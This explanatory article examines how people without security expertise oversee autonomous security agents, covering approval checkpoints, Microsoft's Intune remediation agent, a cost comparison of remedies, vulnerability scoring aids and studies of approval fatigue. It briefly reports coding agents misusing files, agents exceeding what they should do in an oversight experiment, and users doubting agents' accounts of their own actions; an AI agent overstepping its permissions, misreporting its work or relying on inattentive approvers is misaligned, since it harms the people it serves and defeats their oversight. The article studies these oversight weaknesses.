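# Why people without security expertise struggle to oversee autonomous security agents

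## What security agents do and where people decide

A security agent is an AI system that uses software tools to investigate security problems and proposes or makes changes to fix them. Most are built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which handles program code as well as ordinary text. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent runs a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until the task is finished. Software companies use security agents to search their own code for flaws, and IT departments use them to work out which of their computers need attention.

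Many agents ask a person to approve a change before it takes effect. This safeguard depends on the person's ability to judge the change. Often that person is a non-expert, someone who has authority over the system but lacks the security knowledge to tell a good fix from a poor one.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and remediation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker could use. For example, a document viewer may mishandle a malformed file and let the file's author run commands on the user's computer, or a database may be set to accept connections from the whole internet without a password. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each reported software flaw an identifier, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10.

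Microsoft (2026), citing its own Digital Defense Report, counted roughly 40,000 new entries in the CVE catalogue in the first half of 2026 and warned that attackers can develop a working exploit for a new vulnerability in under a day. Most entries concern software that a given firm does not own, but someone has to find the ones that matter, and the need for this sorting is a major reason to use security agents.

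A patch is a change to a program's code that is meant to remove a vulnerability. Remediation is any action that removes or reduces a security risk. Examples include installing a patched version of the document reader, switching off the feature that contains the flaw, uninstalling the program, or disconnecting a computer from the network until a patch exists.

Writing a patch and installing one are usually different people's jobs, and security agents now exist for both. Microsoft (2026) describes a system codenamed MDASH, in private preview as of June, in which a panel of specialised agents looks for vulnerabilities in a company's software, confirms that they are real and passes them to the engineers' own repair process. For installation, there is the Vulnerability Remediation Agent in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's computers and phones. It deals with flaws that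 the software's maker has typically already patched, on machines that have not yet received the update.

### From raw data to a changed system

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides an agent's operation into a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. An agent may select an action, execute it and observe the result many times within a single plan, and simple agents skip planning and reflection. Suppose a firm has 200 laptops with an outdated document reader. To the person responsible for the laptops, the work on this vulnerability looks more like the following sequence.

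1. The agent collects data, such as the programs and versions on each laptop. Someone has decided beforehand which machines and records it may read.
2. It finds a problem by matching the reader's version against known vulnerabilities. An agent that works on source code would read the code instead and try to trigger the flaw. A person may dismiss the finding as a false alarm.
3. It ranks the problem against all the others. A person may change the order, or may have set the rule that produces it.
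4. It proposes a fix, here an update to the reader. A person may ask for an alternative.
5. It seeks approval. A person accepts, refuses or postpones.
6. It applies the update, or an administrator does. A person may choose the hour and the machines, and may prefer a staged rollout, which starts with a few laptops and continues only if those keep working.
7. It verifies the result by checking that the vulnerability is gone and the laptops still work. A person may accept the outcome or order a rollback, which returns the laptops to their earlier state.

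The order of these steps is not fixed. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called RepairAgent that searches a codebase for material to use in a repair, writes a candidate patch, tests it, and revises it if a test fails. Such an agent can do much of its verification before any person sees a proposal. An agent that updates office laptops can verify less in advance, because some failures appear only after the update is installed on them.

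The visible decision comes at step five, but steps two and three have already determined much of it. If the agent ranks a fix sixtieth and leaves it off the first page, nobody decides whether to approve or refuse it. The administrator with the 200 laptops therefore decides only among the fixes the agent selected, and can judge that selection only by going back to the longer list.

### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

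Engineers classify these systems by what a person can do when the agent makes a change. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot make a given change until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. Under full automation, the agent acts without routine human involvement.

Having an administrator in the loop differs in practice from having one on the loop when the administrator does nothing. If an administrator in the loop has gone home for the weekend, the laptops stay vulnerable until Monday. With the administrator on the loop, the update installs on Saturday, and any problems it causes continue until somebody notices.

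Shahriar and colleagues use a finer scale. A Level 0 system only makes recommendations, a Level 1 system assists a human operator, and a Level 2 system carries out parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points. A Level 3 system plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human intervention. The levels describe how much authority designers give a system, not how capable its model is, so the same language model can power a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that agents built for attack, such as those that test a network by trying to break in, had more autonomy than agents built for defence, which more often need human approval.

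One supplier may divide decisions between people and agents in several ways. Microsoft's overview of its Intune agents lists a Device Offboarding Agent, which looks for computers that an organisation no longer uses and needs an administrator's approval before removing any. It also lists a Change Review Agent, which evaluates approval requests and recommends how to respond. An administrator who relies on these recommendations still formally makes the decision, but bases it partly on the agent's judgement.

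Most research prototypes are designed to run without a person. Nie and colleagues examined 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026. They classified 95% as having fully autonomous workflows, 8% as having a human on the loop, 5% a human in the loop and 3% an interactive or collaborative arrangement. The figures add up to more than 100% because one system can belong to several categories. PentestGPT, an agent for testing a network's defences, counts in all three human categories because a person watches its evolving plan, types the commands it proposes and works with it throughout.

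The imbalance is real, but the 95% figure is doubtful. Nie and colleagues cite only 44 papers as fully autonomous in their discussion, and they do not explain the gap. They also class a system built at NVIDIA for sorting vulnerability reports as fully autonomous, but elsewhere list it as an example of checkpoints for human approval. Counting the distinct papers they cite under the three human categories gives a more reliable figure of 13 out of 100.

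The imbalance is also among experiments. Many of the papers concern simulated attacks or benchmark tests, where agents can't disrupt a real business and don't need anyone's permission. Only 6% of the systems had a component dedicated to writing patches. The survey is good evidence that researchers have concentrated on making agents act, but it doesn't measure how often a commercial agent changes a customer's computers without asking.

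### Microsoft's agent in Intune

Microsoft started cautiously with its Vulnerability Remediation Agent. When the company presented it in March 2025, the agent gave administrators a prioritised list of suggestions and the steps to carry them out. Microsoft called this "the first step toward vulnerability remediation at scale".

Microsoft's administrator guide *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, as it stood in April 2026, describes an agent that uses data from Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, to produce a ranked list of suggestions. An administrator starts each run by hand and cannot pause or stop it. A few top suggestions appear on an overview page and the rest on a separate tab.

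Each suggestion has five fields:

- suggested next steps, each a link to detailed instructions
- impact, based on an exposure score from Defender
- exposed devices, a count of the affected computers that leaves out servers
- status, which starts as "Not applied"
- last applied, the time at which an administrator marked the suggestion as done

"Impact" here means the organisation's exposure to attack. A newcomer could easily think it means the update's effect on the people using the computers, which none of the five fields covers.

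The instructions for a suggestion depend on what needs fixing. For an application, the agent may recommend a newer version or an Intune profile that restricts how the application behaves. For Windows, it may recommend an update policy, with advice on update rings (groups of computers that each receive an update at a different time). There is also a section for recommended settings, but a fault had disabled it when Microsoft wrote the guide.

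The agent begins a Windows suggestion with "Expedite" when the vulnerability's CVSS score is 9.0 or higher, and recommends sending the update to devices immediately. The published score normally rates the flaw in general terms, so it is the same for every organization. "Expedite" is therefore a good indication of severity, but the administrator has to find out separately whether it is an acceptable time to restart the computers.

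After following the instructions, the administrator can select "Mark as applied". This records the administrator's own statement that the work is complete, along with the time, but does not change any device. An administrator who updated only 150 of the 200 laptops can click the button and get the same status as one who updated them all. The agent's logs do not record when anyone applied a remediation, so they cannot be used to catch a mistaken click, and removing the agent also deletes the marks. To check the work, the administrator can run the agent again later and compare the new results with the old.

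In this version, the agent does the first four steps of the sequence and a person does the rest, which is Level 0 on the scale that Shahriar and colleagues use. A bad suggestion does no harm until an administrator acts on it.

On 17 November 2026, *What's New in Microsoft Intune at Ignite* (Microsoft, 2026) announced a newer version of the agent, in limited public preview, that can "build and execute agentic remediation playbooks for prioritized risks". A playbook is a prepared sequence of actions, which here include automated patching of applications and operating systems. Microsoft shows a remediation plan that covers choosing the application and the devices that will receive it, deploying it and monitoring progress. IT staff can run the agent from the Intune admin centre at any time.

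Microsoft mentions no approval step in its description of the playbooks, and the administrator's role depends on where that step comes, if there is one. An administrator who must approve the whole plan before it starts is still in the loop, though one approval may now cover dozens of actions that the older version left people to do by hand. If the playbook proceeds unless somebody stops it, the administrator is on the loop. In both cases, an error in the agent's plan can reach the laptops without anyone carrying out the individual steps, or perhaps even noticing them.

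### The people who approve

Outside large companies, the person with the authority to approve a security agent's actions can be almost anyone. In a large company, that person may well be the specialist that the word "administrator" suggests.

The owner of a home computer has full authority over it but usually no security training. They may know exactly what they use it for, such as tax records, a child's homework, or an old printer that works with only one version of its driver, but be unable to connect any of that to a message about a vulnerability. They generally have no colleague to ask and no spare computer on which to test a change.

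In a small firm, one IT administrator may look after the laptops, email accounts, door-entry system and telephones. The administrator can easily follow the Intune instructions, but deciding whether they are the right instructions is harder and competes with the day's other work. Frequent approval requests add to the problem because people pay less attention as they answer more of them, an effect called approval fatigue.

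When an agent proposes a patch, a developer without security training can judge whether the code is tidy, whether it fits the rest of the program, and whether the existing tests still pass. It is harder for them to see how an attacker could get around the patch, because that takes knowledge of how attacks work, and ordinary programming gives little practice in that.

Junior analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack, may also oversee agents. Nie and colleagues describe Cognitive SOC, a research system for such teams in which agents sort alerts, gather evidence and write a cited account of the incident, while the human analyst decides how to respond. A junior analyst knows the vocabulary and may correctly conclude that an attacker has reached a particular server. But whoever runs the part of the business that relies on that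 server should judge whether the firm can do without it for an afternoon, and the analyst may not know who that is.

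## What has to be weighed in choosing a remedy

A vulnerability usually has several remedies, and the best one depends partly on facts about the organisation that security tools rarely collect. Suppose a clinic takes appointments through a web server, and the server's document upload feature has a flaw. An agent may propose installing the patch immediately. The clinic could instead switch off uploads and patch on Sunday, wait for its next maintenance session, take the server off the network, or do nothing.

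### The possible remedies

| Remedy | Protection | Disruption | Effort | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch now | Removes the flaw, if the patch works | A restart in working hours, and perhaps a fault in the new version | Moderate but urgent | Usually possible, sometimes slow |
| Block the feature, patch later | Closes the known route of attack until the patch is in | No uploads for a few days | Two jobs instead of one | Easy, since staff can switch the feature back on |
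| Wait for maintenance | None until then | Little | Little | The clinic can act sooner if it changes its mind, but cannot undo an attack |
| Disconnect | Stops attacks from the network | No online booking at all | Little technical work, a lot of telephone calls | Easy, though lost bookings may not come back |
| Accept the risk | None | None | None | As for waiting |

Only a patch or a newer version can remove a flaw completely without removing functionality, as Souppaya and Scarfone explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Patching is therefore the natural default, but an organisation can't always patch at once. The software's maker may not have released a patch, or may have stopped supporting the product. The organisation may also face an operational constraint, which is a need such as uptime, compatibility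 or a maintenance window that limits when or how it can apply a fix. For example, the clinic might have to test the patch first, or update another program that exchanges data with the server.

Every organisation accepts some risk by default, because any program it runs may contain flaws that nobody has reported. Accepting a known risk deliberately can be sensible if existing protections stop the attack or if an attacker would gain very little. The danger usually grows once a flaw becomes public, so the clinic would need to review the decision from time to time.

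Souppaya and Scarfone also describe transferring risk, for instance by buying insurance or moving to an online service whose supplier does the patching. Insurance reduces the clinic's share of the cost of an attack but leaves the server just as vulnerable.

### Comparing remedies by expected cost

One way to compare these options is to estimate what each would cost on average if the clinic faced the same situation many times:

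L = pD + bB + c

- L is the expected cost of the option.
- p is the chance of a successful attack if the clinic chooses it.
- D is the cost of that attack.
- b is the chance that the fix breaks the service.
- B is the cost of the resulting outage.
- c is the planned cost, including staff time and any interruption that the clinic has arranged in advance.

Better protection lowers p. A fix that staff can quickly reverse lowers B, because the outage ends sooner.

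The numbers in this example are invented. A successful attack would cost the clinic $200,000, and an unplanned outage would cost $20,000. If the clinic does nothing, the chance of such an attack within 14 days is q. Patching now reduces that chance to 0.05q, since an attacker may strike before the patch is installed or find a way around it, but it has a 10% risk of breaking the server because nobody has had time to test the patch. Blocking uploads until Sunday reduces the chance of attack only to 0.15q, but has a 2% risk of breaking the server.

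| Option | p | b | c | Expected cost | Cost if q = 10% | Same, but B = $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch now | 0.05q | 10% | $1,500 | $3,500 + $10,000q | $4,500 | $8,500 |
| Block the feature, patch on Sunday | 0.15q | 2% | $2,400 | $2,800 + $30,000q | $5,800 | $6,600 |
| Wait 14 days | q | 2% | $300 | $700 + $200,000q | $20,700 | $21,500 |
| Disconnect | 0 | 0 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

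For patching now, the attack term is 0.05q × $200,000, or $10,000q. The outage term is 10% of $20,000, or $2,000, and the planned cost adds $1,500. The other rows work the same way.

Waiting is cheapest when q is low, but its cost rises quickly with q. It costs the same as blocking the feature when $700 + $200,000q equals $2,800 + $30,000q, at a q of about 1.2%. Below that, the clinic should wait. Blocking is cheapest from about 1.2% to 3.5%, and patching now is cheapest from 3.5% to 55%. Above 55%, the clinic should disconnect the server and take bookings by telephone.

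So at a q of 10%, the agent's proposal to patch immediately is right. But suppose the outage would fall in the week of the clinic's vaccination campaign and cost $60,000 instead of $20,000. Nothing about the flaw, the patch or the attackers has changed, yet blocking the feature is now $1,900 cheaper than patching. The switch happens once B passes about $36,000. At $60,000, patching now isn't the cheapest option at any value of q: waiting is cheapest up to about 1.2%, blocking from there up to 18%, and disconnecting above that. (If the campaign also makes a planned disconnection more expensive, blocking stays ahead for longer.)

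The table leaves out accepting the risk indefinitely, because its cost depends on how long the clinic keeps the server. The flaw remains after day 14, and the cumulative chance of an attack keeps rising. A 14-day comparison would exclude that later risk, so this option would look $700 cheaper than waiting, since the clinic never pays for the patch or risks a breakage.

### Who knows which number

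A security agent may well estimate q better than anyone at the clinic. It can read the technical description of the flaw, check whether the upload feature is reachable from the internet, and look for published attack code. But it won't learn from these checks that the vaccination campaign starts on Monday, or that the receptionists threw out the paper diary last year. Simon (2024), in *Assistive vs Automatic Remediation*, similarly argued that security software may hold findings from the whole organisation but often lacks the business context, so an automatic fix can cause an outage. Simon worked for a company that sells remediation tools, but still advised most teams to keep a person in the decision.

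Someone has to combine the manager's estimate of B with the agent's estimate of q before choosing a remedy, because either party can choose wrongly alone. Suppose B is $60,000 and q is 10%. An agent that assumes B is the usual $20,000 will patch now, and the clinic will pay $1,900 more on average than it needed to. A clinic manager who knows B but guesses that q is 1% will wait, which costs $14,900 more than blocking the feature. With these numbers the manager's mistake is much worse, though a large enough B would reverse that.

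Estimating the other quantities requires both kinds of knowledge. For D, the agent can work out that an attacker would gain full control of the server, while the clinic knows what records are on it and what it owes the people in them. For b, the software's maker may know how often a patch causes trouble elsewhere, but only the clinic is likely to know about the old label printer that depends on the current version.

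### What the common aids measure

Few organisations write out a formula like this for every flaw. They rely on published scores and lists, and so do many agents.

The most familiar measure is the CVSS severity score. The US government's National Vulnerability Database states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The published figure is normally a Base score, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* defines as a worst-case severity that takes no account of any particular system. A flaw with a score of 9.8 therefore keeps that score whether it is on the clinic's booking server or a spare machine in a cupboard.

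FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, strongly recommends that users adjust the Base score for current threats and for their own surroundings. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, the adjustment for surroundings covers existing protections and how important the system is to its owner, but somebody has to supply that local knowledge. The adjusted score still describes how bad the flaw is, so the clinic has to find out separately what the remedy would disrupt.

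The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability "in the wild" within the next 30 days, and is recalculated daily, according to Radical Notion's *What is EPSS?*. A fifth version came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 published vulnerabilities. Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* a test of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above harmless ones. The new version scored 0.633, against 0.514 for the old one, on a scale where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

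Knowing how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability is very useful for deciding what to fix first. Empirical Security notes that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more means fixing over half of all published vulnerabilities, and attackers will use only a small fraction of those.

EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world over 30 days, while q is the probability of a successful attack on this clinic's server over 14 days, so the EPSS figure can't be used as q in the formula. Suppose EPSS gives the flaw 60% and the clinic's own chance is 3%. A manager who uses 60% will disconnect the server at a cost of $9,000, when blocking uploads would have cost $3,700 on average. The gap between the two probabilities depends on how exposed the server is and how many servers attackers target, and EPSS measures neither for an individual clinic.

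The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of flaws that attackers have already used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, well under 1% of the vulnerabilities that EPSS scores. A flaw's presence on the list is strong evidence that the danger is real, but its absence is much weaker evidence of safety. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on mitigation (CISA, 2026). Attackers may therefore be using a flaw that CISA hasn't yet confirmed, or one for which nobody has worked out a remedy.

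In June 2026 CISA built the list into a new order to US civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of each fix by four questions:

- Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw on the list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

If all four answers indicate danger, the agency must fix the flaw within three days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If none does, the fix can wait for the next system upgrade. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

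The order sensibly divides the work between central experts and local staff. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE entry, and the agency that owns the machine works out whether it is exposed. The agency's answer can change the deadline. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a vendor of vulnerability-management software, explains that an agency gets more time if it takes the machine off the public internet.

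But the calculation includes only one local fact, exposure, which bears on the chance of attack. None of the four questions covers what the fix would interrupt. An agency whose work would be interrupted has to ask for special treatment. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that CISA tells agencies to contact it if they would have "severe difficulty" applying a particular patch.

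Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) requires more local judgement. It is a decision tree that uses the answers to a few questions to assign a level of urgency instead of a number. In the version from CISA (2022), the four levels are Track (fix on the normal schedule), Track* (the same, with closer monitoring), Attend (fix sooner than normal) and Act (fix as soon as possible). The questions cover exploitation, automation and technical control, as well as how much essential work depends on the software and how badly an attack could harm people.

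Suppose attack code for the clinic's flaw is public but nobody has reported an attack, and that an attacker could automate every step and gain total control but would do little harm to the public. The result is Track* if online booking only supports the clinic's essential work, and Attend if booking is itself essential. Once attackers start using the flaw, the result is Act in either case. A clinic manager can say whether booking is essential far more easily than they can interpret a score of 9.8, and SSVC is designed that way. The CERT Coordination Center, which develops SSVC, writes in *What is SSVC?* that every question and result "must be explainable to the non-expert".

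SSVC still doesn't determine which remedy to use. CISA tells analysts to record whether a fix would need exceptional downtime or reduce what the system can do, but this information does not change the priority. A result of Act means the clinic should hurry, but the clinic has to decide whether to patch, block uploads or disconnect.

An agent has the same gaps as the aid its designers choose. *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that cut 3,983 findings from security scanners to 82 high-priority items. Its ranking discards anything with a CVSS score below 7 and sorts the rest into bands by severity. The system can show an analyst that a flaw is on CISA's list, but being on the list doesn't raise the flaw's rank. A flaw that scores 6.5 and is under attack on the clinic's most important server would be discarded, while one that scores 9.8 on the machine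 in the cupboard could stay. A person must approve any action that would affect a running service, but that person starts from the shorter list.

tarhou (2026), in *Chokepoint Finder*, a freely available agent, takes remedies as the things to rank. One patch may remove dozens of vulnerabilities, so the agent scores each action by the risk it would remove after all the actions above it on the list. In terms of the formula, the clinic pays the planned cost and runs the risk of breakage once, but reduces the chance of attack through several flaws. A patch that looks too disruptive for one flaw may be well worth installing for five.

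The two designs also handle missing information differently. CISA's tree has no "unknown" answer, so analysts must make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. Chokepoint Finder treats missing or outdated evidence as a reason to hold the action back. For the clinic, this seemingly cautious choice means waiting, which is by far the most expensive option in the table when q is 10%.

### Where the formula fails

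The formula works only if every harm has a price. An attack on the booking server, or a bad patch that takes it down, might delay a patient's cancer referral. The clinic could put a dollar figure on a missed diagnosis and add it to D and B, but then a large enough saving in staff time would justify a small increase in the chance of a death. Many people would reject that trade. A better approach is to rule out any option that puts patients at serious risk and then compare the costs of the rest. CISA's tree similarly treats harm to people as a separate question. If multiple deaths are likely, the combined rating for essential work and public well-being is high, no matter how little anyone's work depends on the software.

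An average also doesn't show whether the organisation could survive the worst loss. A 10% chance of losing $200,000 has the same expected cost as a certain bill for $20,000, but a clinic with $100,000 in the bank could pay only the second. To avoid ruin, it may reasonably buy insurance or choose a remedy with a higher expected cost. An attack also harms patients whose records are stolen, so a clinic that counts only its own losses will set D too low.

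The formula also assumes that the attack hasn't happened yet. If an intruder is already inside the server, patching fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove them. For this reason, when CISA (2026) announced its new order, it told agencies to check in certain cases whether an attacker had got in before the patch. Chokepoint Finder likewise does not patch a server that is under active attack.

The most common difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities well. Estimating q at 4% rather than 3% changes the clinic's best choice, but the evidence will seldom support such a fine distinction, so it helps to try a range. If the clinic, with B back at $20,000, can say only that q is between 1% and 20%, waiting could cost anything from $2,700 to $40,700, and patching now from $3,600 to $5,500. Across that whole range, patching is never more than $900 worse than the best option, so the clinic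 can patch without settling the exact figure. With B at $60,000, the same test favours blocking the feature, so a rough idea of B may help more than a better estimate of q.

When people can't estimate even a range, they need a rule. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. This advice is reasonable for the owner of a home computer, who will probably never estimate q. If the clinic followed it during its vaccination week, it would patch now and pay the extra $1,900.

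## Why non-experts misread recommendations and approve them anyway

An approval request protects a system only if the person who receives it notices it, pays attention long enough to take it in, understands it, knows what to do about it, and is willing and able to do it. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), by Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out these steps for computer security in general, building on a model of how people respond to warnings. Cranor offered them as a checklist for finding out why people fail, and noted that in practice people may skip or repeat steps.

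Many of Cranor's examples are messages with a right response, such as a browser's warning about a fraudulent website. The designer knows what people should do and has to get them to do it. An agent's request has no response that is always right, since the clinic manager should accept some proposals and refuse others. This adds a step to the list, because the person has to judge whether a proposal is good after understanding it and before acting on it.

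### Noticing the request

People seldom miss an approval request entirely, because the agent waits until they answer, but keeping their attention on it is harder. Cranor describes habituation, the tendency for a message to have less effect as people get used to it, and warns that frequent alerts about small risks can lead people to ignore similar alerts about severe ones. For example, after forty requests to read a log file, a request to delete a database looks much like the others. Approval fatigue includes both habituation and ordinary tiredness.

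Agents often ask users for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in use and found that 15 ask for approval while they work. They note that asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

Most of the evidence on how people answer comes from studies of coding agents like this one. Most of the people in these studies write software for a living, but many of them are not security experts.

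For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

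In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read requests carefully. Some of the difference may come from selective attention, since 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. For example, a proposal to update a document reader looks routine even if the update will stop an old printer from working.

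Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

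Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because the reviewer can see it, whereas approving an action requires predicting its effects. Developers who inspected diffs, which show added and removed lines, were also less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny. If this explanation is right, a security agent's patch may get more scrutiny than its request to change a firewall setting, even when the setting matters more.

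Both surveys rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues also point out that it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless action without studying it.

Usage records avoid the first problem, but they can be hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues. That rate alone doesn't show how well users spot bad requests. If 7 requests in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93, but so would someone who refused 7 at random and caught, on average, about half of one bad request.

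Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some of the actions went further than they should have, and participants explicitly approved most of these.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 were confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports, the AI model in 168 and the software around it in 218, with many reports counted under more than one cause.

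In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, because approving each action can mean answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but users could also have switched off the prompts out of impatience or confidence in the agent. These reports also can't show how often careless approval leads to harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which people approved everything and nothing went wrong.

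### Understanding the recommendation

People can concentrate on a security task and still fail because they don't understand it. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program, on 12 experienced email users. PGP gives each person a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which only they hold, to decrypt those messages. Before the test, none of the 12 could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography.

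Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes, with the manuals available, to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, encrypted and signed. Sheng et al., who tested a later version of the program about six years afterwards, report that only 4 of the 12 participants signed and encrypted a message correctly. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Two noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe the program had encrypted it automatically. Whitten and Tygar concluded that PGP 5.0, despite its attractive interface, was not usable enough to protect most computer users.

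Part of the problem was that PGP gave ordinary words special meanings. It rated each key for "validity", meaning how sure the user was that it belonged to the person named on it, and for "trust", meaning how far to rely on that person to vouch for other people's keys. A newcomer could easily give both words their everyday sense and would then have no reason to look them up. Users could make the same mistake with "impact" in Microsoft's Intune agent, where it does not mean disruption.

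PGP also displayed the prompt "Do you really want to delete these items?" before deleting any key. A user could usually get a deleted public key back, but losing a private key without a backup made everything encrypted with the matching public key permanently unreadable. Anyone can understand the question, but answering it correctly requires knowing this difference, which the prompt doesn't mention.

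The experiment was small, the software is old, and the participants had to operate a program, whereas someone supervising an agent may only have to say yes or no. That is easier, but failure is harder to notice. Most people who can't use an encryption program find out because they never manage to send an encrypted message, while someone who approves a change without understanding it sees the same confirmation as someone who understood it.

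An agent's yes-or-no request resembles a phone permission prompt. Wu and colleagues cite work on Android permissions by Felt and colleagues (2012) as evidence that displaying a request does not ensure that users understand it. Some requests also contain too little information for anyone to understand what they would allow. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of their 290 reports.

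People may also overestimate what they understand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved. In the interviews, where a researcher could ask follow-up questions, almost half said they understood this only partly or not at all. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." Many survey respondents may also have meant that they understood the output, because 62.6% doubted that agents' reports of their own actions were accurate.

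Advice could fill the gap, and people do seek it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis of 435,207 public posts by non-experts (Pattnaik et al., 2023). Requests for help with security and privacy were common, and users largely struggled to solve these problems on their own.

Following advice can require knowledge the reader lacks. Zheng and colleagues wrote a plain-language guide for users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. The guide recommends installing security patches immediately and waiting three to five days before installing any other update. To follow this rule, the user has to read the release notes and work out whether an update is a security patch.

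### The Aegis4All study

Zheng and colleagues also built Aegis4All, an add-on for OpenClaw, and tested it on people with no technical background. It makes OpenClaw inspect its own security settings, score them out of 100 and list the problems in order of priority. It can then add rules for safe behaviour to the agent's configuration and provide step-by-step guides to the remaining fixes.

None of the 10 volunteers had worked in computing or had professional experience of programming or system administration. All had used chatbots, but only one had tried an autonomous agent. Each ran the scan, added the rules, consulted the guides, applied fixes and scanned again, and completed a questionnaire before and after.

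All 10 participants completed the scan on their own and applied at least one fix. Every participant's score improved, and the average rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six people completed every fix, all of them among the seven who said they had a basic understanding of the guides. The other four, including the three who found the guides confusing, completed only some. Zheng and colleagues conclude that non-technical users find it harder to interpret the guidance than to operate the tool.

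That conclusion fits the results but rests on very few people. If understanding made no difference, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 30. If one of the six had failed and one of the three confused people had succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the first group one time in three.

The participants also reported their understanding after the task, and someone who had just finished every fix would be more inclined to call the guides clear. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether Aegis4All works better than an ordinary instruction sheet. Zheng and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

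The score comes from the tool's own checklist. A critical problem lowers it by 7 points, a high-severity one by 4 and a warning-level one by 3. Fixing two high-severity problems therefore raises the score by 8 points, more than fixing one critical problem. A rising score shows that people did more of what the tool recommended, but they may have left the most serious problem in place.

The questionnaires suggest that participants learned from the exercise. Their average self-rating for security knowledge and attitudes rose from 3.29 to 3.61 out of 5, with the largest gain in the ability to check their own setup. Their self-rated awareness of the risks fell slightly, which they explained by saying the task had exposed gaps in what they thought they knew. They rated their confidence in changing the settings lowest both times, at 2.40 and then 2.90.

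After the task, participants rated their agreement that the tool had reported genuine problems at an average of 4.40 out of 5, and their feeling of control over the process at only 3.30. They were probably right about the problems, but they had little means of checking. Because the experiment included no deliberately bad recommendations, it shows that some non-experts can carry out an agent's advice, but not whether they would recognise advice they should refuse.

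### Judging a plausible proposal

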